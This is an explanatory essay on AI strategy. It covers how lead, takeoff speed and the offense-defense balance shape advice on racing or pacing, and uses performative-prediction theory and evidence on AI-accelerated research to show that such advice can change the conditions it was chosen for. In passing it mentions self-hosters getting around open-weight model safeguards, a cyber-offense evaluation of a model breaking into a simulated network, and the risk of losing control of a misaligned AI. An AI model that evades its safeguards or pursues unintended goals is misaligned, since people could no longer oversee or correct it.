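# AI strategies that change the strategic conditions they were chosen for

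## How AI strategy depends on lead, takeoff speed and the offense–defense balance

AI strategy covers the large choices governments and AI companies make about the technology: how fast to develop it, who may use it, and what to keep from rivals. Most advice on these choices is conditional. An adviser might tell a government to race (develop AI as fast as possible to be first or stay ahead) when a rival is close behind, and to pace itself (develop more slowly than it could) when the rival is far behind.

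Such advice depends mostly on three conditions. The *lead* is how far the front-runner is ahead of the next developer or country. *Takeoff speed* is how fast AI goes from automating much of AI research to far exceeding human ability. The *offense–defense balance* compares the resources needed to attack successfully with those needed to prevent the attack. Together, these conditions make up the *strategic regime* in which someone chooses a strategy, and advice of the form "in conditions X, do Y" is a *regime-contingent recommendation*.

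### Some basic terms

A modern AI model consists of billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, which the developer sets by training the model on data. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train, study and run models. It comes from specialized chips in large data centers, and governments can restrict the supply of chips more easily than the spread of ideas.

Some developers keep their models' weights secret and sell access. Others publish the weights, and anyone can run and modify these open-weight models, but nobody can recall them. Developers usually train models to refuse dangerous requests, but people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, as NIST (2026), the US standards agency, noted when it assessed the Chinese model GLM-5.2.

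Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. It is a cheap way for a developer that is behind to catch up, because it requires only a large collection of the stronger model's answers.

Automated AI research means using AI to do the work of the people who improve AI. Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* estimates that a few hundred people do software research at a frontier lab, and argues that automation could raise this to the equivalent of millions. Research would speed up by much less than the workforce grows, because experiments and training runs still take time. Estimates of the initial speed-up range from 2 to 20 times.

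### Lead

An AI lead can be measured in months or in capability. When progress speeds up, a lead of the same number of months becomes a wider gap in what the models can do, just as a ten-second gap between two runners covers more meters when both run faster.

To measure a lead in months, an evaluator finds how much earlier the leader had a model as good as the follower's best. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) did this for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. It assigned each model a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and modeled the probability that the model solves the task as σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped function that equals one half when capability matches difficulty. CAISI fitted these values to the results of 35 models on 16 sets of tests. DeepSeek V4's estimated capability was level with that of OpenAI's GPT-5, released about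 eight months earlier.

The same model looked about two months behind on the tests that DeepSeek chose for its own technical report. CAISI had committed to its tests before it saw the results, and some of the tests were not public, so its figure is probably the better guide to general capability, though a US agency is not a neutral judge of a Chinese competitor. The research group Epoch AI found a similar gap using its own index. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14.

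The lead can look tiny when measured in test scores. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) reported a 2.7% gap between the top US and Chinese models, citing Stanford University's AI Index. Both kinds of figure can be right, because strong models all score near the maximum on an easy test. In CAISI's results, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100% on one mathematics contest and DeepSeek V4 scored 97%. On a test of translating software between programming languages, they scored 78% and 44%.

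Converting the gap into months is complicated because companies release models at intervals, so the follower's model rarely has an exact match among the leader's, as the blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. Comparing it with the next weaker American model overstates the gap, and comparing it with the next stronger one understates it. scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth trend line to each country's models and measure the gap between the lines. Depending on the method, advisers may quote four months or eight from the same data.

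### Takeoff speed

Takeoff speed affects how much people can prepare while AI capabilities are increasing. If the increase is slow, they can monitor it and add protections along the way, but if the same increase happens quickly, they have to rely on the protections they already have.

Estimates of takeoff speed are forecasts, and they measure different intervals. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy measures the time from when AI can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it can readily automate 100%. "Readily" includes having enough compute to run all the copies needed. Davidson contrasts this with the definition in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which runs from human-level AI to AI far beyond human level. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* estimates the time between a series of milestones.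 One is a "superhuman coder", which would let a company use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human researchers, each doing the coding part of AI research 30 times as fast.

These measures can give opposite results. Suppose AI took eight years to go from performing 20% of tasks to performing all of them, then one more year to become superintelligent. The takeoff would be slow by Davidson's measure and fast by Bostrom's. A recommendation that applies "if takeoff is fast" is therefore unclear unless its author names the two milestones between which takeoff is measured.

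Much of the disagreement about takeoff speed is about what happens after AI takes over AI research. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, the answer depends on *r*, the returns to software research. If *r* is above 1, each round of improvement makes the next come sooner and progress accelerates, but if it is below 1, progress slows again after the initial jump. Two things lower *r*: good ideas get harder to find, and researchers working in parallel hinder each other.

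### Offense–defense balance

If a forty-dollar bicycle lock takes a thief an hour to cut, the offense–defense balance favors the owner, but it shifts toward the thief once a cheap tool can open the same lock in ten seconds.

The concept of an offense–defense balance comes from the study of war. Cunningham (2025), reviewing the literature, quotes a summary of the political scientist Robert Jervis's version, which concerns whether taking territory is easier than defending it. As offense gains the advantage, arms races become more intense and war more likely. One definition in that literature is the cost of the forces an attacker needs divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. A value of three means the attacker must outspend the defender three to one.

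Nobody has a way to measure this ratio for AI, but evaluators can test how well a model attacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a July 2026 test of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, shortly before its open-weight release. The model had to break into a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the strongest American models reached 28.5. The network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the test measured only the offensive half of the ratio.

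The balance also depends on how much both sides spend. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) uses simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks on software flaws. In both, growing investment by the two sides favors offense when spending is low and defense when it is high. This is encouraging for organizations that spend heavily on security, such as large banks. But *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which looks at organizations with weak security, points out that the result only matters if companies invest in their defense.

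There is more than one offense–defense balance, so a claim that defense is winning should specify where and for whom. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, a 2025 study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined nine arguments for offensive advantage in cyber conflict and nine for defensive advantage, and concluded that cyber alone is too varied for a single answer. In biology, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that offense currently has the advantage and that AI may increase it.

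### How common advice depends on the regime

| Condition | Common advice | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Long lead | Spend part of it on safety | The follower cannot catch up in the meantime |
| Short lead | Race, or seek an agreement | Slowing down alone gives up first place |
| Fast takeoff | Prepare beforehand | There will be little time to react |
| Slow takeoff | Adapt on the way | Problems show up while they are still small |
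| Cheap offense | Restrict access to strong models | A few attackers can do great harm |
| Cheap defense | Release models openly | Defenders gain more than attackers do |

A short lead supports two opposite recommendations, to stay ahead or to slow down together. Anthropic's 2026 paper on American and Chinese AI in 2028 argues that democracies must stay ahead, largely by not helping China catch up. Anthropic's chief executive also signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter from 1,171 employees of AI companies. It describes every company and country as under pressure not to slow down alone, and asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development together. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* goes further by recommending a scenario in which American and Chinese government action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The two positions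 can be combined by holding a lead and negotiating from it.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives the usual reasoning about takeoff speed. If superintelligence develops slowly, states and societies can adapt, but an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, could produce superintelligence much sooner.

The rows of the table also interact. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that even in a gradual takeoff, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years could be enough for one project to dominate the rest. If technology advances ten times as fast as before, a three-year lead equals thirty years of progress at the old pace. Kokotajlo acknowledges that the argument fails if leaks also become ten times as frequent. Whether a lead counts as long or short therefore depends on takeoff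 speed, and four months may be trivial in a slow takeoff but decisive in a fast one.

The fullest attempt to set out advice by combinations of conditions is by Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman (2026), in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. Sullivan was US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025. They ask whether AI will reach superintelligence, whether breakthroughs are easy to copy and whether China is racing, and the answers give eight possible worlds. Where superintelligence is within reach, copying is hard and China is racing, they would tighten export controls as far as enforcement allows and consider a government crash program. Change only China's strategy, and the United States could comfortably slow down for safety's sake. In a world with no superintelligence, easy copying and a racing China, they suggest that Washington might do best to open-source or widely license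 safe versions of key systems. (The offense–defense balance is not one of their axes, though it comes in through their advice on resilience.)

### The strategy acts on the regime

The strategies on the right of the table help determine the conditions on the left, although each row presents its condition as outside anyone's control.

- **Racing:** a country that races because its lead is short may spur its rival to race too, and find the lead no longer than before.
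- **Pausing:** a pause meant to slow the takeoff may let unused chips pile up (a *compute overhang*), so that capability jumps when development resumes.
- **Export controls:** cutting off a rival's chips lengthens the lead at first and gives the rival a strong reason to build its own.
- **Open release:** a developer that publishes a model because defense has the advantage also hands it to attackers, and may shift the balance that justified publishing.

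Sullivan and Feldman acknowledge that policymakers' decisions help determine which world emerges, "at least on the margins", but their own scenarios suggest that the effect can be larger. In the world where China is not racing and copying is hard, they expect that China "would likely flip into racing mode overnight" if the United States reached superintelligence. American success would then end the conditions that had made a measured pace sensible. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, says that decisions about AI research, development and deployment can likewise shape whether cyber tools favor attackers or defenders. Such decisions can also have unintended effects. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that software built to help defenders find security flaws may also help attackers.

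A strategy is *self-confirming* if it is still recommended in the regime it produces, and *self-undermining* if it is not. Racing is self-confirming if it makes the rival race, since each side can then cite the other's racing as its reason. Slowing down because of a long lead is self-undermining if the follower uses the time to close the gap.

Neither label means that a strategy is good or bad. Two countries can keep giving each other reasons to race until they reach a disaster that both would have made sacrifices to avoid. A strategy may also use up its own conditions on purpose, as when someone saves for a year off work and then takes it. The mistake is to continue a strategy after its condition has gone, or to fail to foresee that it would go.

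### Three sources of change

Judging how a strategy changes the strategic conditions it was chosen for requires separating its direct effect from other actors' responses and from trends that would have happened anyway. For example, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* that the relevant gap is the one that would exist if the United States slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, which depends on domestic compute, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States through channels such as distillation, smuggled chips and espionage.

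Suppose the leader is eight months ahead and stops for six months. If the follower keeps progressing at the same rate, the lead shrinks to two months. But if half of the follower's progress came from copying the leader, and there is now nothing new to copy, the follower gains only three months and the lead is still five. The follower may also change its plans in response. It may see a chance to catch up and double its spending, or it may take the stop as a sign of good faith and slow down as well. The same six-month stop could therefore leave the lead almost gone or nearly intact.

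The three sources are just as easy to confuse in hindsight. In late November 2026, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, and named export controls, a crackdown on distillation and chip supply as pressures on Chinese labs. This does not prove that export controls work, because nine months is well within the range of four to 14 months that Epoch AI has recorded since 2023, and the crackdown on distillation is a separate policy. To credit either policy with the change, we would have to estimate what the gap would have been without it.

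## Checking whether a recommendation survives its own effects

Before a policy starts, advisers need to estimate how it will change the strategic regime and check whether their advice would still hold after that change. Advice can fail this check even if it is right about present conditions.

### The test

The test has three steps:

1. Write the rule that matches each possible regime to a strategy, including regimes that do not exist yet.
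2. Write the regime that each strategy would produce once other actors have responded to it.
3. Look up each of those regimes in the rule, and see whether the rule still recommends the strategy that produced it (self-confirming) or a different one (self-undermining).

Let f(c) be the strategy the rule recommends in regime c, and let g(s) be the regime strategy s produces. Strategy s passes the test if f(g(s)) = s.

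Ryan Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) provides a rule of the kind that step 1 requires. (Misalignment means that an AI pursues goals its developers did not intend.) Plan A is for a world with strong international cooperation, which allows a slow takeoff and about ten years of safety work. Plan B is for a world where the US government secures one to three years of lead time. In Plan C, a leading company uses its own lead of two to nine months for safety work. Plan D is for a company with little interest in the problem, where a small internal team does what it can with limited compute.

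Plan C shows how steps 2 and 3 work. A company that uses a six-month lead to slow down may end up level with its rivals, and its leaders may then lose patience with safety work, creating the conditions for Plan D. Or its caution may persuade the government to step in and secure more time, creating the conditions for Plan B. Plan C undermines itself either way, but this matters only if the regime changes too early. If the safety work takes four months and the rivals need six to catch up, the company can finish before it loses its lead. Step 2 should therefore cover how quickly the regime changes as well as what it becomes.

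### A worked example

Suppose a country leads in AI and has to choose between slowing down and racing. If its lead is long, it has time for safety work that racing would skip. If its lead is short, slowing down may let a less careful rival finish first. Here are some invented figures for the risk of catastrophe:

| | Slow down | Race |
|---|---|---|
| Long lead | 10% | 20% |
| Short lead | 40% | 30% |

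Comparing the two figures in each row gives a simple rule: slow down if the lead is long, and race if it is short. But the country's choice may also determine which row it ends up in. With two strategies and two possible leads, there are four ways the lead could respond:

| How the lead responds | If the country slows down | If the country races | Self-confirming | Lowest risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
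| Always long | Long lead, 10% | Long lead, 20% | Slowing | Slowing, 10% |
| Always short | Short lead, 40% | Short lead, 30% | Racing | Racing, 30% |
| Reinforcing | Long lead, 10% | Short lead, 30% | Both | Slowing, 10% |
| Reversing | Short lead, 40% | Long lead, 20% | Neither | Racing, 20% |

The rule gives the right answer if the country's lead does not depend on whether it races or slows down. For example, the country should slow down if its lead will stay long because the rival cannot get enough chips to catch up either way, and it should race if its lead will stay short because the rival copies every advance within weeks.

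In the reinforcing pattern, slowing keeps the lead long and racing shortens it. This could happen if racing alarms the rival into starting a crash program. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* gives the Manhattan Project as a precedent, because the American bomb led the Soviet Union to build its own, and a strategy that looks good in isolation can backfire once other actors react. Slowing can also lead competitors to slow down. This happens in a model described by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy when a company credibly commits to a slower pace.

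Both strategies are self-confirming in this pattern. A country that races finds its lead short whenever it checks and correctly concludes that a country with a short lead should race, while a country that slows down finds its lead long and is also right to continue. Yet the racing country faces three times the risk, and it can't detect its mistake from its own situation.

In the reversing pattern, the leader's lead shrinks when it slows down and grows when it races, as it would against a rival that moves at a constant speed whatever the leader does. Neither strategy is self-confirming, because the rule is to race when the lead is short and slow down when it is long. A country that followed the rule would keep switching between the two.

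The best result in this pattern is the 20% risk from racing with a long lead. To get it, the country must keep racing even though the table shows a risk of only 10% for slowing down with a long lead. Slowing down would shorten the lead, and the risk would then rise to 40%. The country therefore needs a commitment that is hard to reverse, such as a law or a multi-year budget. The exception, again, is when the dangerous stage of development is short. The country could then race until just before that stage, slow down, and finish it before the rival catches up.

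### Why the best strategy can fail the test

The test holds fixed the regime that a strategy produces and checks whether another strategy would do better there. A country whose choice changes the regime needs instead to compare the result of slowing in the regime that slowing produces with the result of racing in the regime that racing produces. In the reinforcing pattern, the result is 10% for slowing and 30% for racing. In the reversing pattern, it is 40% for slowing and 20% for racing.

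The difference is starker if the risk from racing with a long lead is 5% instead of 20%, perhaps because finishing early leaves time to fix problems before anyone else can cause them. Racing is then better than slowing in both rows, so the rule always selects racing. If the lead responds in the reinforcing way, racing is the only strategy that passes the test, yet it gives a risk of 30%, while slowing fails and gives 10%. A strategy that passes the test can therefore be worse than one that fails. A failure is a warning that the present reason for the strategy will disappear, so whoever recommends it needs another reason to continue or a plan for stopping.

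Much of the debate about racing depends on which version of the table is closer to the truth. The case for an American race to superintelligence assumes that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the same assumptions make the race extremely dangerous, because it would raise the risks of great-power war, of losing control of the AI and of undermining liberal democracy. They describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each country would rather slow down if it were confident that the other would too. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each would rather race whatever the other does.

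The original table, with 10% for slowing and 20% for racing when the lead is long, is similar to a trust dilemma. The altered table, which changes the 20% to 5%, is similar to a prisoner's dilemma. Which game applies depends on whether a country that is safely ahead reduces the danger more by taking its time or by finishing sooner. If taking its time is better, mutual reassurance may be enough to keep both countries slow. Otherwise, each country will be tempted to break any agreement, so the agreement needs enforcement.

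### The Lucas critique

Economists faced a version of this problem in the 1970s. They advised governments using large statistical models of how spending, investment and prices respond to economic conditions, estimated from past data. To compare policies, they ran each one through the model and left the estimated relationships unchanged.

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas objected that the relationships in economic models describe decisions by people and companies, who take into account what they expect the government to do. If the government adopts a new policy, they will decide differently, and the old relationships will no longer hold. A model may therefore forecast the next few months well and still be useless for comparing policies.

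One of Lucas's examples is the Phillips curve, a historical pattern in which higher inflation went with lower unemployment. It seemed to show that governments could get more jobs by accepting more inflation. In Lucas's model, producers who see the price of their own goods rise cannot tell at first whether demand for those goods has grown or all prices are rising, so they produce more when inflation is higher than they expected. Data from a period of steady inflation would seem to show a reliable trade-off, but if the government raised inflation permanently, producers would come to expect it and output would return to normal.

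Lucas's example of a tax credit for investment shows how large the error can be. Economists had estimated the effect of such credits by treating each one as permanent. But a company that expects a credit to end soon has a strong reason to invest before then. With Lucas's interest and depreciation rates, the effect is about seven times that of a permanent credit if the credit always disappears quickly, and about 4.5 times if it is available for one year after an average of five years without it.

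Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese models trail American ones by an average of seven months comes from a period when American companies were racing and selling access to most of their models. It may predict next year's gap well if nothing changes, but it is a poor guide to the gap after an American slowdown, because how much Chinese developers spend, copy and keep secret depends partly on what they expect American developers to do.

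Past data can still be useful despite the critique. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) accepts that the critique applies to its own method, but cites an argument that small interventions can escape it because the public takes a long time to notice them. That argument might cover a company's two-week delay of one model, but it would not cover a national pause.

McKay and Wolf (2023), in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, predict the effects of larger changes, such as a new policy rule, by combining evidence from several different policy surprises, including news about future policy. Their predictions avoid Lucas's objection if effects are proportional to the size of the change and people respond only to the path they expect policy to take, not to the reasons for it.

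AI strategy probably violates both conditions. McKay and Wolf consider their method less suitable for policies that move the economy to a new long-run state, such as a change in the inflation target, and a race to superintelligence would change far more than that. Their second condition also fails when the policymaker knows something others do not. If a leading developer suddenly stopped training, its rivals might conclude that it had seen something alarming or was close to a breakthrough, and they might respond more to that conclusion than to the pause itself.

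Lucas concluded that only the effects of well-understood rules can be predicted with any confidence, because people respond erratically to a series of unexplained decisions. A government that wants to predict how others will react to its AI policy therefore has a reason to announce the conditions under which it would speed up or slow down.

### Why good plans need commitment

In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) argue that a government can do worse by always choosing the best policy for the current situation than by binding itself in advance. This can happen even if the government knows exactly how people will respond and takes full account of the future.

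Suppose it is best if nobody builds houses on a flood plain, but once houses are there, it is best to protect them with dams and levees. People build there because they know the government will protect their houses, and the government then pays for the dams and levees. It could avoid this cost by prohibiting construction or by making a believable promise never to build levees.

Kydland and Prescott call a policy consistent if it is the best choice at every point in time, given what has already happened and that the government will choose in the same way later. This is close to what self-confirming means here. They also studied governments that repeatedly estimate how people behave, choose the best policy, and find that behavior has changed. In most of their model economies, this process settled on a policy that was consistent but not the best available, while in some it never settled and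 made the economy less stable.

The reversing pattern raises the same difficulty. A leader that reconsiders every year will slow down whenever its lead is long, and everyone can predict this. But if a government commits itself so firmly that it cannot stop racing when its lead is long, it also cannot stop if it discovers that racing is more dangerous than it thought.

### Performative prediction

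Computer scientists have developed a more exact theory of choices that change their own conditions, starting with predictions. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default charges the borrower a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call such predictions performative because they affect the outcomes they predict.

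Their framework carries over to strategies in general. Let D(s) be the conditions that choice s produces, and let R(s, D) be the expected loss from making choice s under conditions D. They define two kinds of good choice:

- A choice s* is performatively stable if it gives the lowest loss under the conditions it produces: R(s*, D(s*)) ≤ R(s, D(s*)) for every alternative s.
- A choice s* is performatively optimal if it gives the lowest loss when each alternative is judged under its own conditions: R(s*, D(s*)) ≤ R(s, D(s)) for every alternative s.

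Stability and optimality differ only in the last term. Stability holds the conditions fixed while comparing alternatives, as the consistency test does, and optimality lets the conditions change with each alternative. In the worked example, "self-confirming" means performatively stable and "lowest risk" means performatively optimal.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. Suppose the coin would land heads 70% of the time, but that forecasts influence it. For every percentage point by which the forecast exceeds 50%, the chance of heads rises by a fifth of a point. A forecast of 75% raises the chance by five points, to exactly 75%, so the forecast is correct and therefore stable. But a forecast of 83% does slightly better on the usual measure of accuracy, the average squared error. It raises the chance of heads to only about 77%, so it is too confident, but it also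 makes the coin more predictable, and the second effect outweighs the first. (The average squared error falls from 0.188 to 0.183.)

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, distinguish these two effects as learning (doing well under current conditions) and steering (moving to conditions that allow a better result). Suppose a country in the reinforcing pattern is racing with a short lead and faces a 30% risk. If it slows down, its risk rises to 40% while its lead is still short, then falls to 10% once its lead has lengthened. An adviser who counts only the initial rise will always recommend racing.

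Steering is harder to justify with evidence. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that anyone can check stability with data from current conditions, but generally cannot use those data to learn how another choice would perform under the conditions it would create. A racing country can observe its short lead but not the lead it would have had if it had slowed down. The strategy already in force therefore has an advantage in any debate that admits only direct evidence.

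#### When repeated re-optimizing settles down

Perdomo and colleagues also study what happens if a decision-maker repeatedly chooses what is best for the latest conditions. The answer depends on three quantities:

- ε is the sensitivity of the conditions, or how far they move when the choice changes by one unit.
- β is how much a change in conditions changes the slope of the loss, and so how strongly it pulls the best choice away from where it was.
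- γ is how sharply the loss curves upward around the best choice. A high γ holds the best choice in place.

If ε < γ/β, the process converges to a single stable choice, and each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is one half, five rounds remove about 97% of the distance. The guarantee also requires a loss that is smooth and curves upward everywhere. Perdomo and colleagues show that the process may not converge if any one of these conditions fails.

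Suppose an adviser recommends cutting a country's speed of AI development by 10% for each extra month of lead, and each 10% cut shortens the lead by half a month. If the country unexpectedly gains a month, the adviser recommends a 10% cut. That cut loses half a month, so the adviser recommends restoring 5% of the speed, and the corrections keep getting smaller. If each 10% cut shortens the lead by two months instead, every correction is twice as large as the one before. The country soon swings between its highest and lowest speeds, which is the reversing pattern.

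Perdomo and colleagues give an equally simple case with no stable choice. A forecaster picks a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 if the number is at least one half and 1 if it is lower. A forecaster who always picks what would have been right last time will alternate between 1 and 0 and be completely wrong every time. The best choice is one half, which this method never reaches.

The reversing pattern has no self-confirming strategy because it involves sudden jumps. In the 1950s the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani and the social scientist Herbert Simon proved that a public forecast can come true even though it influences the outcome, as long as the outcome responds to the forecast without jumps. By the same reasoning, if the country could choose any speed between slow and fast, and if both the rule and the lead changed gradually, some intermediate speed would produce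 a lead for which the rule recommends exactly that speed.

#### How far stable and optimal choices can be apart

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) explains that researchers often look for stable choices instead of optimal ones because stable ones are easier to find. This substitution is safe when the feedback is weak. Perdomo and colleagues prove that every stable choice lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one, where L measures how much the loss itself changes with conditions. If the choice has no influence on conditions, ε is zero, so stable and optimal choices coincide.

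When feedback is stronger, a stable choice may be the worst one available. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, prove this with a short example. Suppose the choice is a number s, which produces the condition z = εs, and the loss is −βsz + γs²/2. With β = γ = 1 and ε = 0.75, the best choice for a given z is s = z, so each round of re-optimizing multiplies s by 0.75 and moves it towards zero, the only stable choice. But once z has responded, the loss is −0.25s², which is highest at zero. Each round of re-optimizing therefore makes the eventual result worse, even though it reduces the loss under current conditions.

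Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that accurate predictions are always achievable, however strongly they influence events, but that they are often undesirable. A forecast that a rival will race may be accurate because the policy based on it made the rival race, in which case its accuracy does not justify the policy.

### Where the analogy with AI strategy fails

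These results were developed for banks and online platforms, but AI strategy differs from their work in three ways that make mistakes harder to correct.

#### There are few repetitions

A platform can replace its model many times. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, mention a few dozen times a year as a realistic limit and consider even that a serious constraint. They also argue that the assumption of weak, gradual feedback is often false because people act on thresholds. For example, a doctor treats a patient once the predicted risk is high enough, and the patient's prospects then change abruptly. Rival governments may likewise do little until some event persuades them to begin a crash program.

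Without that assumption, finding a stable choice can be very difficult. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that the search is PPAD-hard once feedback passes the convergence threshold, and researchers believe no algorithm can solve PPAD-hard problems efficiently in general. But Farina and Perdomo (2026) show in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* that a random mixture of several choices can be stable even when no single choice is, provided the loss is convex (bowl-shaped).

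But finding a good mixture takes many trials. Farina and Perdomo's fastest method needs a number of deployments roughly proportional to the number of adjustable features, and they prove that in the worst case no method can do much better when high accuracy is required. A government may get to choose its approach to superintelligence only once or twice, so it has to predict the response to its choice rather than discover it by trial and error.

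#### Some steps are irreversible

The conditions an AI strategy produces depend on its timing and on what came before, whereas in the basic theory the same choice always produces the same conditions. Slowing down might have kept a rival calm in 2023, but it may not calm a rival that has since built its own chip industry. Nobody can take back published weights, and a catastrophe would end the sequence of choices.

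Researchers have extended the theory to conditions that depend on the whole history of past choices, and Farina and Perdomo's mixtures can be stable there too. The extension helps when conditions change slowly. It offers little protection if one trial does permanent damage, because the guarantee applies to the average over all trials.

Step 2 of the consistency test must therefore start from the present position. "Slowing keeps the lead long" may be true before a race begins and false once it has begun. A country that is already racing in the reinforcing pattern cannot assume that slowing down now will bring it to the 10% result. It may first have to go through a period of 40% risk, and the lead may never recover.

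#### Opponents reason about the rule itself

Perdomo and colleagues include people who adapt on purpose, such as loan applicants who change their finances to look creditworthy. But in their setting the bank moves first, and the applicants respond to the model it has published. The performatively optimal choice is a Stackelberg equilibrium, the best move for a player who goes first, cannot take the move back, and knows how others will react.

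Countries and AI companies rarely have that advantage. They often move at the same time and in secret, and each tries to predict what the other will do next. They also respond to the rule behind a decision, not just the decision itself. If a rival knows that the leader slows down whenever its lead is long, the rival can hide its best models to make the lead look longer than it is. A rival may also give up on slowing down if it knows that the leader races whenever the lead is short, since it expects a race as soon as it gets close.

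A rule can also improve the rival's response. A leader that promises to stay slow only as long as its rival does, and can show that it is keeping the promise, gives the rival a reason to stay slow as well. The response g(s) in step 2 then depends on which rule the rival believes the leader is following, so an adviser can't treat it as fixed. To estimate it, the adviser needs an equilibrium model, in which each side's strategy is the best reply to the other's.

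## Estimating how racing or slowing changes takeoff speed

To apply the consistency test, an adviser has to predict the regime each strategy would produce. A leading developer affects takeoff speed more directly than any other part of the regime, because that speed depends heavily on how the developer uses its own chips and models.

A strategy can change when takeoff begins, how long it lasts, or both. Suppose AI would otherwise automate most AI research in January 2028 and far exceed human ability in January 2029. If racing brings both dates forward by six months, everyone has less time to prepare, but takeoff still lasts a year. If racing brings only the second date forward, takeoff is faster. Forecasters often estimate how far a policy moves a single date, but estimating its effect on takeoff speed requires estimates for both dates.

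### How racing speeds up progress

Racing can speed up AI progress by adding compute, by devoting more of it to research, and by bringing forward the use of AI to improve AI.

#### More compute

Companies that race buy more chips and build more data centers, and each impressive AI system helps them raise money to build more. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models how slower growth in compute would affect AI progress. Developers improve AI by training it with more compute and by finding better algorithms, which requires experiments that also use compute. In this model, if compute grew half as fast, AI's abilities would also grow half as fast. But the model assumes that AI cannot keep accelerating its own progress on a fixed stock of chips. If it can, progress depends less on new chips than the model implies.

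New data centers also take time to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* forecast that investors would expand step by step because returns are uncertain, and that larger projects would take longer to go from first plans to a working product. A company that decides to race today must therefore rely at first on chips it already has or has ordered.

#### A larger share for research

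A developer can change how it uses its chips much sooner. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives the example of a company that spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research and 19% on serving customers. Capabilities research includes training stronger models, running experiments, generating training data, and running AI agents that help with these tasks. The company could race harder by moving chips from customers to research, but it would lose revenue that could have paid for more chips.

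#### AI that improves AI

*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is the most detailed outside look at how much AI speeds up research at a leading company. METR concluded that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that most of the acceleration is probably due to AI (summarized in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can check little of this.

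Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In a separate estimate based on that figure, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' effective output. Kwa assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

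Compute and AI labor also reinforce each other. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Doubling labor alone makes progress about 46% faster, doubling compute alone makes it about 37% faster, and doubling both makes it twice as fast. A company whose researchers become more productive therefore has a strong reason to give them more compute. METR attributes 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to AI, but Tadepalli puts the share below half after separating out the likely increase in research compute. A limit on research compute would slow the acceleration more if more of it comes from compute.

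AI research may be fully automated sooner without an intelligence explosion following. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the feedback loop into three stages: better models supply more research labor, the labor adds to total research effort, and the effort produces better models. METR's findings convinced Davidson that the first stage is much stronger than it had seemed, but only slightly changed Davidson's view of the second, because a shortage of compute for experiments could still slow research later. Davidson therefore shifted a lot toward expecting early automation, but only moderately toward expecting an explosion.

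### What METR's doubling time measures

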